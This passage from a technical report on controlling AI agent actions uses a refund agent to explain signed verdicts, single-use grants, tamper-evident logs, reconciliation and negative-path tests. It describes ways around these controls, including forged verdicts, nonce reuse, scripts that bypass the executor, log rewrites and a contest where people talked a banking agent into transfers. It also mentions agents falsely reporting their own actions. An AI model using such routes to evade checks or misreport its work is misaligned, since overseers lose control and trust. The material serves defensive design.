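The decision point and the executor compute the hash separately, perhaps in different programming languages, so they must encode the same refund as exactly the same bytes. According to *Provable Authority*, the encoding must fix the field names and their order, the format version, the representation of decimals, currencies and times, the treatment of empty fields, and the form of Unicode text. The Unicode form matters because "é" can be stored either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so the same refund to a customer called René could have two different hashes. RFC 8785, a published method for writing JSON data deterministically, covers some of these rules but doesn't specify which fields a refund needs.

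If an encoding gives equal refunds different hashes, the executor refuses a legitimate refund, and the problem gets fixed after somebody complains. Probably nobody notices when different refunds get the same hash and one verdict covers both. Suppose the canonical action contained just "amount: 4000", with no unit. The decision point could approve 4,000 cents and the executor could process the amount as dollars, yet both would compute the same hash. The signature and hash checks would pass, and the customer would receive $4,000 instead of $40.

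It is therefore safer to include a field when in doubt, although each extra field can give otherwise identical actions different hashes. ZeroGate's canonical action includes the runtime's name, so the same write from two runtimes has two hashes and needs two passes.

Refunds are easy to encode completely, but shell commands aren't. Wang acknowledges that the encoding can't capture every side effect of a command. If the agent asks to run a script, the hash can cover the command and the script's contents, but not what the script later downloads.

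### Who can make a verdict

In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026), the system signs a decision with Ed25519 if the recipients need to verify it independently. If they share a secret key, it can use a message authentication code. It may leave the decision unprotected only during local development.

The choice between a code and a signature matters most when there are several executors. Suppose the shop has one executor for refunds, one for email and one for discount codes, and all three check verdicts with the same secret key. An intruder who takes over the email executor gets the key and can write an allow verdict for a $4,000 refund, which the refund executor will accept because the tag is correct. With signatures, the email executor has only the public key, which can't produce verdicts.

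A separate secret for each executor would solve part of this problem, since the email executor's key would no longer work for refunds. But each executor could still forge verdicts for itself. If the finance team later asks whether the decision point allowed a certain refund, the tag can't prove that it did, because the refund executor could have made the tag. Proving it requires a signature whose private key has stayed on the decision point.

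### Open Agent Passport and the Policy Decision Record

A verdict can be signed without anything checking it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a specification for authorizing tool calls. Its passport is a signed document that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as a maximum amount per transaction. Before each tool call, a hook in the agent's framework compares the call with the passport and with a set of rules for that kind of action. One published rule set covers refunds. The result is approval, denial or escalation to a human, along with a signed log entry.

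Uchibeke requires five properties:

- **Determinism.** The same call, passport and rules always give the same decision.
- **Completeness.** Every valid input gets a decision.
- **Fail-closed.** An invalid passport or missing rules lead to a denial.
- **Non-bypassability.** The call can't run without an allow decision.
- **Auditability.** Every decision produces a signed record.

Completeness here means only that the evaluation always returns an answer, which is much weaker than complete mediation. It doesn't cover calls that never reach the evaluation. Only non-bypassability covers those, and it is the one property the algorithm can't provide. Uchibeke states that it depends on the framework calling the hook. If a framework runs some tools through separate code, as OpenAI's kit does with handoffs, a call could run without any decision, and the missing signature wouldn't stop it. The shop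 could close this gap by having the refund tool require and check a signed decision that includes fields for the exact action and a nonce.

The evidence for OAP comes from a contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. With a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). With a restrictive policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. But the restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so it allowed no transfers. The contest shows that persuading the model didn't affect the policy engine, but not how well OAP separates good transfers from bad ones. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops OAP and ran the contest, notes that the participants mostly tried persuasion instead of attacking the protocol.

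*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) proposes a Policy Decision Record meant to travel between systems. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final. The record is a signed statement that ties a decision and its constraints to the hash of an intended transaction. It also names the decision's subject and audience; the audience corresponds to the intended executor in the refund verdict. So far the record is an item on a research agenda drawn from a survey of 317 works, and the survey reports no test of it.

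Blockchain networks already reject any transaction without a valid signature from the account, so operators can put the policy check into the component that signs. According to Algithami, the company Turnkey keeps the account's key in isolated hardware, which signs only transactions that satisfy the policy. The signature then also serves as the verdict, and no executor can skip checking it. Safe, a type of account controlled by a program on the blockchain, can require several owners to approve a transaction. A shop could similarly require signatures from both the decision point and a manager for refunds above $100.

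Putting the policy in the signer works only if nothing else has the key and the recipient checks signatures. The shop's payment company may instead accept any request that contains the right password.

### Separating the decision from the permission

A verdict can become outdated before the executor acts on it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the verdict into parts. Its specification, EBL-Core, starts with a contract that records the decision and everything it relied on: the exact action, the policy versions, the evidence, the circumstances and the period of validity. The contract itself doesn't permit anything, but if the decision is "allow", the system can issue a grant, which is permission to perform that action once. Redemption is when the executor tries to use the grant.

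A grant begins as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and these final states cannot change. If the shop discovers a fraud and revokes a grant just as the executor redeems it, only the change that reaches the record first takes effect. The record also prevents reuse. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce only distinguishes one contract from another, and that two executors can both accept the same nonce unless they share a record of its use.

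In their example, a company's treasury may transfer up to 10,000 units of a digital currency to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes 7,500 with a maximum fee of 25. A root policy, which ordinary rules can't weaken, permits up to 10,000, and the everyday policy permits up to 9,000. The decision also requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. If someone changes the recipient to Bob after the decision, the grant no longer matches the transfer. If the approval expires before the grant is redeemed, the transfer fails even though the action is unchanged.

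EBL-Core's second check of the circumstances could prevent a duplicate payment in the earlier example of the held $150 refund, if the colleague issues the refund by phone after the grant. If the recorded circumstances include earlier refunds on the order, they no longer match at redemption, and the executor refuses to pay again. An ordinary signed verdict would still pass because the action hash is the same.

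This strictness also blocks harmless refunds, because a new policy version invalidates every outstanding grant, even if the new rules would allow the same action. Few people will notice if grants last five minutes, but if managers approve refunds in the evening for payment the next morning, a small policy edit overnight could send them all back for a new decision.

EBL-Core also requires the final check, the use of the grant and the effect to happen as one indivisible step. A bank that keeps its grants and balances in the same database could do this, but the shop can't, because the money moves in the payment company's systems. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, tested their design only with a simulated transfer and grants held in one program's memory, where this problem doesn't arise.

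### ZeroGate

In ZeroGate, an approval service signs a short-lived pass for one exact action. When the action is ready, a local gate carries out checks much like those in `execute`, marks the nonce as used and saves a receipt, all in one database transaction. The gate then permits the action, which takes place outside the transaction. Wang, who works for the company behind the system, calls the gate's decision "admission" to distinguish it from the action's effect.

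The same transaction can also enforce a limit across several passes. In one test, eight processes presented eight different valid passes under a shared limit of three. The gate admitted three and denied five. The shop could use this for its running total per order.

Wang measured how long the checks take by writing 4,800 small files to Microsoft's Azure cloud. In half the attempts, a worker picked up a file and then asked for approval, while in the other half the approval service had already signed a pass. Both modes did the same checks. The first pair of columns below gives the 95th percentile of the time from pickup to permission. The second pair gives the average time from the start of preparation to the confirmed write.

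| Workers | Final check, approval on demand | Final check, prepared pass | Average total, approval on demand | Average total, prepared pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Prepared passes made the final check faster at every load but slowed the whole process. The experiment prepared passes for a batch of 160 files before writing any of them, so each pass had to wait for the rest of the batch. In one write that Wang describes in detail, waiting and other unassigned time took 1,162 of 1,295 milliseconds. A system that prepared passes one at a time would probably wait less, but would still have to do all the approval work.

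All 4,800 writes succeeded, and when Wang downloaded the files separately, each matched its approved contents. The test used one client machine, one storage service and an automated approver with simple rules.

Preparing a pass early is impossible for a refund in a chat, because the executor needs a verdict on an amount that the model hasn't proposed yet. It is also unnecessary, because approval and checking on demand usually took less than 25 milliseconds with one worker, which no customer would notice. Early preparation makes more sense for a list of, say, 500 refunds that a manager approves at four o'clock for payment at five.

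### What a valid verdict leaves open

A signature shows that the decision point issued the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong, as it would be under the mistyped $1000 refund limit.

The facts behind the verdict can also be out of date. The executor compares the policy version in the verdict with the version in its own database. If the finance team has just switched to version 13 but neither the decision point nor the executor has received it, the check succeeds because both still have version 12. ZeroGate has no mechanism for keeping these copies up to date. Wang explains that an executor cut off from the network can't tell whether a permission still holds or was revoked a minute ago. It can refuse everything until it reconnects, or act on information that may be a little old. A short validity period limits how long anyone can use an outdated verdict.

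Reuse becomes a problem again if the shop opens a second data centre and each centre's executor has its own database of used nonces. If someone sends the verdict for the $40 refund to both executors, each finds the nonce unused, and the customer gets $80. Wang gives this as a counterexample to any claim that ZeroGate prevents reuse everywhere. The shop could have the two executors share one database, though this would slow them somewhat. Or it could give them different names, so that the "intended executor" field makes a verdict valid at only one of them. The shop would then need a careful procedure for moving work when one centre fails.

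Restoring a database from a backup also makes nonces used since that backup appear unused. Short validity periods help with this too. If verdicts last five minutes, the executor can wait five minutes after the restore before it pays anything. By then, the verdicts with those nonces will have expired, provided the executor's clock is right.

Wang's other counterexample is a crash between admission and effect. Suppose the executor marks the nonce as used, saves its record and then crashes before it sends the $40. The database shows an admitted refund, but the customer has received nothing. When the agent tries again, the executor rejects the verdict because its nonce is already marked as used. Sending the money first and marking the nonce afterwards would be worse, because a crash in between could lead to a second payment.

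To recover, the shop needs the saved instruction and help from the payment company. Many payment companies accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognize a repeated request and not pay it again. The executor can then resend the saved instruction with the same key, whether or not the first attempt arrived. In Wang's test of such a crash, the receipt survived, the gate rejected the pass when it was presented again, and a test program successfully resent the saved request. The retry was safe because the storage service would not create the same file twice. It also happened within the pass's five-minute validity, and ZeroGate has no procedure for recovering after that. If a payment company doesn't accept idempotency keys, the shop would have to check by hand whether the customer had been paid.

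Finally, a verdict can't prevent actions by other executors, such as the administrator's script with its own key for the payment company. ZeroGate's prototype has a gap of this kind. The file-writing service checks that the receipt matches the pass, but the receipt is unsigned and the service can't look it up in the gate's database, so anyone with the service's access credential could invent a receipt and skip the gate. Wang acknowledges this and treats everything that holds the credential as trusted. Having the gate sign its receipts would help, as would putting the gate and the executor in the same program.

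### A precedent in software builds

Software developers have a similar problem. A program may go through code review, a build and tests before release, but a customer who downloads it can't see whether anyone skipped a step. in-toto is an open framework for checking this. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing hashes of its input and output files. Before installation, a verifier checks that every required step has a record from an authorized signer and that the output files from one step match the input files of the next.

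The executor does much the same with a verdict, and the same limits apply. A valid record for the testing step shows that an authorized signer reported running the tests, but the tests may have been poor. A customer who installs the program without verifying it gets no protection.

The main difference is that a refund verdict has to stop working after one use, whereas in-toto's records stay valid for every customer who installs the verified program. The executor therefore needs a nonce and a database, neither of which in-toto needs. The executor also has to decide before it sends the payment, using whatever evidence has arrived by then, while a build pipeline can collect all its records and discard a bad program before release.

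### When one process decides and acts

A signature adds almost no protection if the same process evaluates the policy and sends the payment. The private key would be in the same memory as the payment code, so an intruder who controlled the process could sign anything or call the payment function directly. The four-line refund function from earlier is just as safe, under the conditions given there.

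For simple rules, it may be best to move the policy into the executor. Wang notes that a policy engine that has the necessary facts can evaluate an action at the last step without contacting another service. If the executor itself compares $40 with the $100 limit, there is no verdict that anyone could forge, copy or use too late. This is harder when the decision depends on a manager's approval, a judge model or a history that the executor doesn't have. It is also harder with several executors, because each needs its own current copy of the rules.

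Signing becomes worthwhile once the verdict leaves the process, even on a single machine. For example, a run that waits overnight for a manager's approval may store its verdict in a file, and another program might edit the file before the run resumes. A message authentication code is enough here because the same program writes and reads the verdict, as long as the key isn't stored next to the file. The nonce is useful even if the verdict never leaves memory, since a payment company's confirmation can still get lost and cause a retry.

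A team that starts with one process can prepare for a later split by making the verdict a required argument of the payment function. When the function moves to a separate service, the team can add the signature without searching the code for callers that don't supply a verdict.

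## Verdict logs and how to find actions that have no verdict

The executor can't stop a refund that the administrator's script sends with its own key, and the executor's database won't show the refund. The shop can still find it afterwards by logging every verdict and comparing the log with the payment company's records.

This comparison is weaker protection than a verdict check in the executor. The executor's check stops a refund without a verdict before any money moves, but only on the executor's own route. The comparison can reveal the refund only after the customer has the money, and somebody has to look. But it covers every route to the payment company, including routes that the shop's inventory missed.

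### What a hash chain reveals

An administrator who sends himself $400 might also edit the log to hide it. To make such edits detectable, engineers link the entries with hashes:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The hash of entry 500 depends on that entry and on the hash of entry 499, which depends on the hash of entry 498, and so on back to a fixed starting value. To verify the log, a program recomputes every hash from the start and compares them with the stored hashes.

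Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps a chain like this. It adds a row for every tool decision, including denials, and for every attempt to authenticate a message. Each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The verification program reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, or contents that don't match the row's own hash.

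Suppose the shop's log has 1,000 entries and someone with full access to the database wants to change it. The last column assumes that the shop keeps a copy of hash 1,000 somewhere else.

| What happens | Recomputing the chain | Comparing it with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 500 and nothing else | Mismatch at entry 500 | Not needed |
| Someone deletes entry 500 and nothing else | Gap before entry 501 | Not needed |
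| Someone deletes the last 20 entries | No error | Hash 1,000 is missing |
| Someone edits entry 500 and recomputes all later hashes | No error | Hash 1,000 differs |
| A refund goes out without any verdict | No error | No difference |

The chain alone can't expose a careful rewrite because the hash function uses no secret, so anyone who can edit the entries can also recompute the hashes. Kodathala notes that if a privileged user rewrites the whole table, only a copy of the latest hash kept outside the system will reveal it. An outside copy is also needed to detect entries cut from the end, since the first 980 entries of a valid chain are also a valid chain.

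Keeping the latest hash elsewhere is called anchoring. aiAuthZ can return that hash, and the operator can save it in write-once storage or a public log. The gateway can't do this itself, so an operator who forgets has a weaker log than the product description suggests. A small shop could email the hash to its accountant every midnight. An intruder who breaks in at 3 p.m. could then rewrite only the entries since midnight without detection. This works only if the person who can edit the log can't also edit the accountant's mailbox.

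Anchoring also makes it hard to backdate a verdict. If the administrator invents an allow verdict on Friday to cover a refund from Tuesday, he can give the entry any timestamp. But he can't insert it among the entries from before Tuesday midnight without changing a hash that the accountant already has. If he adds it at the end of the log instead, its position shows that it was added after the refund.

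An outsider may still have reason to doubt an intact log. aiAuthZ's gateway holds the same secret keys as its users, so Kodathala concedes that the operator can trust the records but an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator cannot.

### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

Checking one entry in a hash chain can take a lot of data. To confirm that entry 500,000 belongs to a log of a million entries, an auditor needs the half a million entries that follow it, most of which are about other people's refunds. At 500 bytes each, they total 250 megabytes.

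A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then pairs the results, until a single hash is left at the root. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define the tree like this:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)

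node = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The different prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a node inside the tree as an entry.

In a tree with four entries, A to D, the log's operator can prove that C is in the log by supplying the leaf hash of D and the node above A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get the node above them, and combines that with the node above A and B. If this gives the root she already has, C is in the log. She sees none of the other entries. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each additional hash doubles the number of entries it can handle. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

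The tree also makes it possible to prove that the current log begins with an older version of it, using at most 21 hashes for a million entries. An auditor who saved last month's root can therefore check, without downloading the log, that nobody has since changed or removed an old entry. Two auditors can also compare their roots to find out whether an operator has been showing them different logs.

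The shop probably doesn't need a Merkle tree for a thousand refunds a month, since a laptop can recompute the whole chain almost instantly. A Merkle tree makes more sense for a payment company that wants each customer to be able to check their own entries.

The shop could also use a rule from Certificate Transparency. Browsers that follow the protocol reject a certificate unless it comes with a log's signed promise to include it within a fixed time. The log returns this promise when someone submits the certificate, so an issuer that skips the log produces a certificate that doesn't work in those browsers. Issuers sometimes give a certificate to the wrong party, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the logs don't prevent this. The protocol's successor, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, keeps the aim of making unlogged certificates unusable.

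The shop's executor could likewise refuse any verdict without signed evidence from the log. Every refund the executor pays would then have an entry, or a promise of one that the auditor can check later. Actions taken by the administrator's script would still be missing from the log, because the payment company doesn't require this evidence.

### An intact log can be incomplete

A hash chain protects only the entries that are in the log. If a refund skips the policy stage, no component issues a verdict, and nothing enters the log. The sequence numbers still run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap, every hash is correct, and the log matches the accountant's copy. The auditor can conclude that nobody has altered the log, but not that it contains every refund.

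Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, had a related fault in 2025. Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training, describes it in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, he got the summary, but the audit log didn't show that Copilot had used the file. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log did contain an event for the interaction, but without the file's name.

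Korman noticed the fault by accident in early July, when he was trying to generate log entries for a product test and some were incomplete. It could therefore occur even when nobody was trying to evade the log. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already demonstrated the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025 and told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros made a similar request, and the audit record listed the files.

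Copilot can read only what the signed-in user is already allowed to open, so the permission check was in place and only the log record was missing. Nobody had tampered with the log, and a hash chain over its entries would have verified without an error. A company investigating a leak could still have wrongly concluded that nobody had opened the leaked file.

The other well-documented case involves Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Knowles (2026) describes it in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, written for Datadog, a company that sells monitoring. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours and compared their actions with the log. Four kinds of action that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing. Someone with editing rights could have removed the agent's login requirement,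 turned off conversation recording, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, without the log showing any of these changes.

All four kinds of event appeared in the log after Microsoft's fix in October 2025. By November, two of them no longer appeared consistently, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. A single successful comparison therefore doesn't show that the log will stay complete, at least for a cloud product that the vendor keeps changing.

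### Records that the agent doesn't write

The shop could ask the agent to report its own actions, and many developers log from inside the agent's code. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents*, argue against relying on such records because a compromised agent can omit, invent or alter entries. They want the infrastructure to record each interaction as it passes through, entirely outside the agent's control. The argument also applies to an agent that mistakenly reports a refund it never sent.

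In the demonstration, three agents manage investment portfolios. One looks for market news, another recommends trades and the third places them. A person approves trades above a certain value. The agents exchange messages only through channels the platform operates. At each step, the platform attaches a trace identifier in a standard web header, so an investigator can follow a trade from the original research query to the broker's confirmation. If the agents had to pass the identifier along themselves, any of them could drop it or attach the wrong one.

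Akidau and colleagues call these transcripts tamper-proof, which is fair when it comes to tampering by agents. Their threat model trusts the platform and its administrators, so hash chains and anchoring are needed to detect an administrator's edits to the transcript store. The paper comes from Redpanda, which sells the platform, and reports a demonstration without measuring how much time the recording takes or how much it costs.

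Like a gateway, the platform can record only what passes through it. To find a refund that the support agent requested from a shell, the shop needs a record from the system that received the request.

### Comparing verdicts with refunds

In reconciliation, accountants compare a company's books with its bank statement and investigate every difference. The shop can do the same with its verdict log and the payment company's list of refunds.

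Suppose the payment company lists 1,000 refunds for one month, while the verdict log contains 1,004 allow verdicts. Comparing the totals would be misleading, because 1,004 verdicts look like more than enough for 1,000 refunds. When the shop matches the refunds with verdicts one by one, it finds 997 pairs:

- 1,000 − 997 = 3 refunds have no verdict.
- 1,004 − 997 = 7 verdicts have no refund.

The three refunds are possible bypasses. The seven verdicts don't violate complete mediation, but they are worth investigating because some of their causes are serious.

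| Difference | Innocent causes | Serious causes |
|---|---|---|
| A refund without a verdict | The verdict falls in the previous month; the log entry arrived late; an employee made the refund by hand under a separate, authorized procedure | The nightly job or the administrator's script paid it; someone stole a key; the executor skipped its check; someone deleted the log entry |
| A verdict without a refund | The payment company was down; the customer's account had closed; the refund is still in progress; the verdict expired unused | The executor crashed before paying; the money went out through another account; someone added a false verdict to the log |

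The nightly job should go through the decision point, even if the policy would have allowed all of this month's refunds. If the finance team marks those refunds as harmless and leaves it unchanged, the job can still issue refunds without a verdict, and the next one could be for $4,000.

Some problems add an entry to both lists. Suppose the decision point allowed a $40 refund on order 7713, but the payment company paid $400. The amounts don't match, so the order appears once as a refund without a verdict and once as a verdict without a refund. The shop should look for such pairs before it investigates the entries separately. This pair would suggest that something changed the amount after the check.

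The shop can automate much of this. If the payment company confirms that it rejected a refund, a program can close the verdict automatically. A refund without a verdict should always go to a person, preferably not the administrator who wrote the script. The log won't help much if nobody has time to investigate three refunds a month.

The shop must also decide how often to compare. If a forgotten program pays out $400 a day, the shop could lose about $12,000 before a monthly comparison reveals the problem. A daily comparison would limit the loss to roughly $400 plus whatever the program pays out before the payment company's list arrives. Daily comparisons produce more false alarms, because many refunds will still be in progress. The shop can reduce false alarms by carrying unmatched items over for a day or two before it raises an alarm, but this also delays real alarms.

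### The identifier that makes matching possible

Matching by amount and time isn't reliable. If the agent refunds $40 to two customers in the same minute, the program has no way to determine which verdict belongs to which refund. If the script sends a third $40 refund a minute later, the program may match it with an unused verdict and report nothing.

Each action therefore needs an identifier that appears in both the verdict log and the record of executed actions. The decision point can create one when it evaluates the refund and write it into the verdict. The executor then puts it in the reference field of the payment instruction, and the payment company returns it in its list of refunds. A retry must keep the same identifier, or one refund will look like two actions. A hold and the later approval should also share one identifier, and only the final allow verdict counts for matching.

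Checking the identifier alone isn't enough, because a program that can read the log could copy an identifier from an unused verdict and attach it to its own refund. The comparison must also check the order, amount, currency and destination, confirm that the verdict came before the refund, and use each verdict only once. Even then, a copied identifier would pass if the program sent exactly the refund that the verdict allowed. The customer would get the right amount, but the refund would break the rules about who may pay.

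If the payment company offers no reference field, the executor can save the company's refund number next to the verdict. Refunds from the script won't have such a record, so they will correctly remain unmatched.

Reconciliation also needs a list of effects, stored where the bypassing program can't edit it. The payment company's list is a good one, because the company has to account for the money. File access can be harder to reconcile. According to Pistachio, when Copilot reads a file for someone, the Microsoft log records the file as part of the Copilot interaction and, by design, omits the entry it would add if the person opened the file directly. When the file's name was missing from the interaction, the log apparently had no second entry to compare it with. Disclosures can be harder still. If the agent mentions a customer's address in a chat with someone else, the transcript may be the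 only record of the disclosure.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system after its sale, and help the organization using it monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article lists specific items to log, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

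*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties when it amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

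The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (*Article 19*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that organizations using these systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

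A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, though an agent that assessed customers' credit could well be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute, which says the choice should follow from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or reconciliation either. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* suggests that a policy engine's allow and deny verdicts can supply log entries that support compliance. That is plausible, but a verdict log won't contain actions that never got a verdict.

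*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI systems share high-risk work, and that many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective human oversight. At the shop, an entry might show that a manager approved a $150 refund at 10:14, but not whether she read the complaint or clicked "approve" on forty requests in a row, though the times of her other approvals might reveal the latter.

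### Keeping the log and erasing personal data

A log that nobody can edit undetected makes it hard for the shop to delete a customer's data when she asks. The entry for her refund might include her name, address and a complaint about a medical product. Deleting the entry breaks the chain, but keeping it may violate data protection law.

The simplest remedy is to log less. Reconciliation needs the identifier, order number, amount, currency, destination and time, but not the complaint. Full transcripts are more sensitive because they can contain everything the model read, and Akidau and colleagues put them under separate access controls. Transcripts can also become evidence, and Office 365 for IT Pros cites a law firm's warning that if records show which files Copilot consulted for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

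For personal data that the log does need, the shop can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and compute the entry's hash from the encrypted text. To erase one customer's details, the shop destroys that customer's key. Nobody can then read the encrypted text, but it stays in place, so the chain still verifies. This also works for old backups of the log, as long as they contain no copy of the key.

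aiAuthZ has a feature that Kodathala calls crypto-erasure, but it works differently. The gateway encrypts the sensitive contents of all rows under one master key. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted contents of old rows, marks the rows as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The row hashes cover the decision and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted text, so the chain remains valid. The shop could then still prove that the gateway allowed a call, without keeping what the customer wrote. But clearing a row doesn't clear the copies in last month's backup, and destroying the master key would erase everyone's data at once.

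A leftover hash can also reveal information, because anyone with a list of the shop's customers could hash each email address and look for a match in the log. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted text, and erase both together.

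## Testing and proving that unapproved actions fail

Reconciliation finds a refund that has no verdict only after the customer has the money. The shop can find many of the gaps that allow such refunds earlier by trying to get unapproved refunds past its own policy layer and checking that no money moves.

### Why tests of permitted refunds miss a bypass

Developers mostly test what a system is supposed to do. They ask the agent to refund $40 on order 7713, the refund appears in the payment company's test account, and the test passes. But the policy allows this refund, so the test would also pass if the middleware were missing, if the pipeline had treated a crashed decision point as permission, or if the agent had called the payment company directly.

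A bypass becomes visible only when someone attempts an action that the policy layer should stop. A negative-path test attempts such an action and then checks that it had no effect.

That check has to look at the payment company's records, because an error message can arrive after the money has gone. The guardrail that ran beside the agent raised its error half a second after the refund. A tester can also read the records too soon. Suppose the executor refuses a $400 refund and writes it to the table of failed refunds, which the nightly job then pays. A test that ends after two seconds passes, and the customer gets $400 at 3 a.m. The shop should therefore read the records again after every scheduled job that handles refunds has run.

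Most of these tests also work better without the model. In Kodathala's study, Fable 5 refused all eight attack scenarios without help from the gateway. A tester who asked such a model for a forbidden refund would see no refund and might conclude that the gateway had blocked it, even if the gateway wasn't connected. If the test program sends the call directly to the middleware or the executor, the model's refusal can't hide a missing check.

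### Ten tests for the refund

Wu and colleagues, who wrote the EBL-Core specification for verdicts and single-use grants, recommend starting each of its adversarial tests from a valid case and changing only one component. For the shop, the tester can get a genuine verdict for the $40 refund, confirm that the executor pays it, and then repeat the attempt with a fresh verdict and one thing wrong. Without the valid case, the tester could miss a misspelled field name that makes the executor refuse every request, and the tests would pass without reaching the checks they were written for.

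| Test | What the tester does | Expected response | Refunds at the payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | Sends the $40 request by itself | Refusal | 0 |
| Deny verdict | Attaches a correctly signed denial of the same refund | Refusal | 0 |
| Changed amount | Attaches the verdict for $40 to a request for $400 | Refusal, because the hashes differ | 0 |
| Expired verdict | Presents a verdict at 14:08 that ended at 14:07 | Refusal | 0 |
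| Reused nonce | Presents one valid verdict twice, a minute apart | One payment, then a refusal | 1 |
| Wrong key | Signs a verdict with a new private key but gives the decision point's key identifier | Refusal | 0 |
| Wrong executor | Presents a signed verdict for the same refund that names another executor | Refusal | 0 |
| Decision point unavailable | Stops the decision point and proposes the refund by the usual route | Error, and no verdict | 0 |
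| Direct call | Contacts the payment company, and then the executor, from the agent's own environment | Connection error or refusal | 0 |
| Simultaneous reuse | Presents one valid verdict 32 times at once | One payment and 31 refusals | 1 |

Several of these tests need properly signed verdicts that no customer request would produce, such as one for the wrong executor. The shop can run a second decision point with its own key to issue them, as long as the production executor never trusts that key.

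The tester should also compare the logged reason for each refusal with the expected one. If the executor rejects a "deny" verdict because its signature is invalid, the test hasn't reached the code that reads the decision. For expiry, Wu and colleagues want tests on both sides of the limit, so the shop should also present a verdict at 14:06, before it expires, and check that the payment goes through. The shop should test a very slow decision point as well as a stopped one, because developers often handle timeouts and connection errors in different code.

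Eight of the ten tests expect no refund, so an executor that refused everything would pass them. The analysis tool in *Agenra* addresses this problem by searching for forbidden sequences of calls and, separately, for a useful one. If it finds neither, it returns "vacuous" instead of "safe". Testing the shop's permitted $40 refund serves the same purpose, so that test is worth keeping.

The direct-call test needs the most work because it should have a version for every route in the shop's inventory. The tester could write an entry to the refund table, pass a $150 request to the supervisor's agent, and try the old payment key that the shop has cancelled. The tester must make these attempts from the agent's real environment, with the agent's network access, files and credentials, because a failed connection from a developer's laptop doesn't show that the agent would fail too.

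### Disabling the policy layer to test the tests

Even if all ten tests pass, they might be too weak to detect a missing check, so the shop should break the policy layer on purpose and rerun them. It makes a test build in which the middleware forwards every call and the executor pays any well-formed request. All ten tests should now fail. In the direct-call test, only the request to the payment company should still be blocked, because the agent has neither the key nor the network access. Any test that still passes wasn't testing the policy layer.

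Disabling one check at a time shows which tests depend on it. If a developer removes only the hash comparison, the changed-amount test should fail and the others should pass. If she switches off the gateway but leaves the executor's checks in place, most tests will still pass, because the executor rejects the unapproved actions that the gateway lets through. This overlap is intended, but it means the gateway needs its own tests.

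The nonce check shows why the table has two tests for reuse. Suppose the developer splits the indivisible step in two, so that one step looks up the nonce and a later one marks it as used. The reused-nonce test still passes, because its two requests arrive a minute apart. The simultaneous test should fail, and if it doesn't, the 32 requests probably aren't overlapping enough.

The disabled build should be a separate program with credentials only for the payment company's test account. A setting that turned off the policy layer in the normal program would be one more way to bypass it.

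Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE's conformance suite with mutation testing, which inserts faults into code to see whether tests catch them. The suite compares the released code with the rules in their paper. It covers 25 obligations in a grid of 352 cells and checks that a matching policy changes the exchange between agent and tool. The tests caught all 20 behaviour-changing faults in single stages and all three in the full pipeline. They did not flag two other pipeline changes because those made no difference anywhere in the grid.

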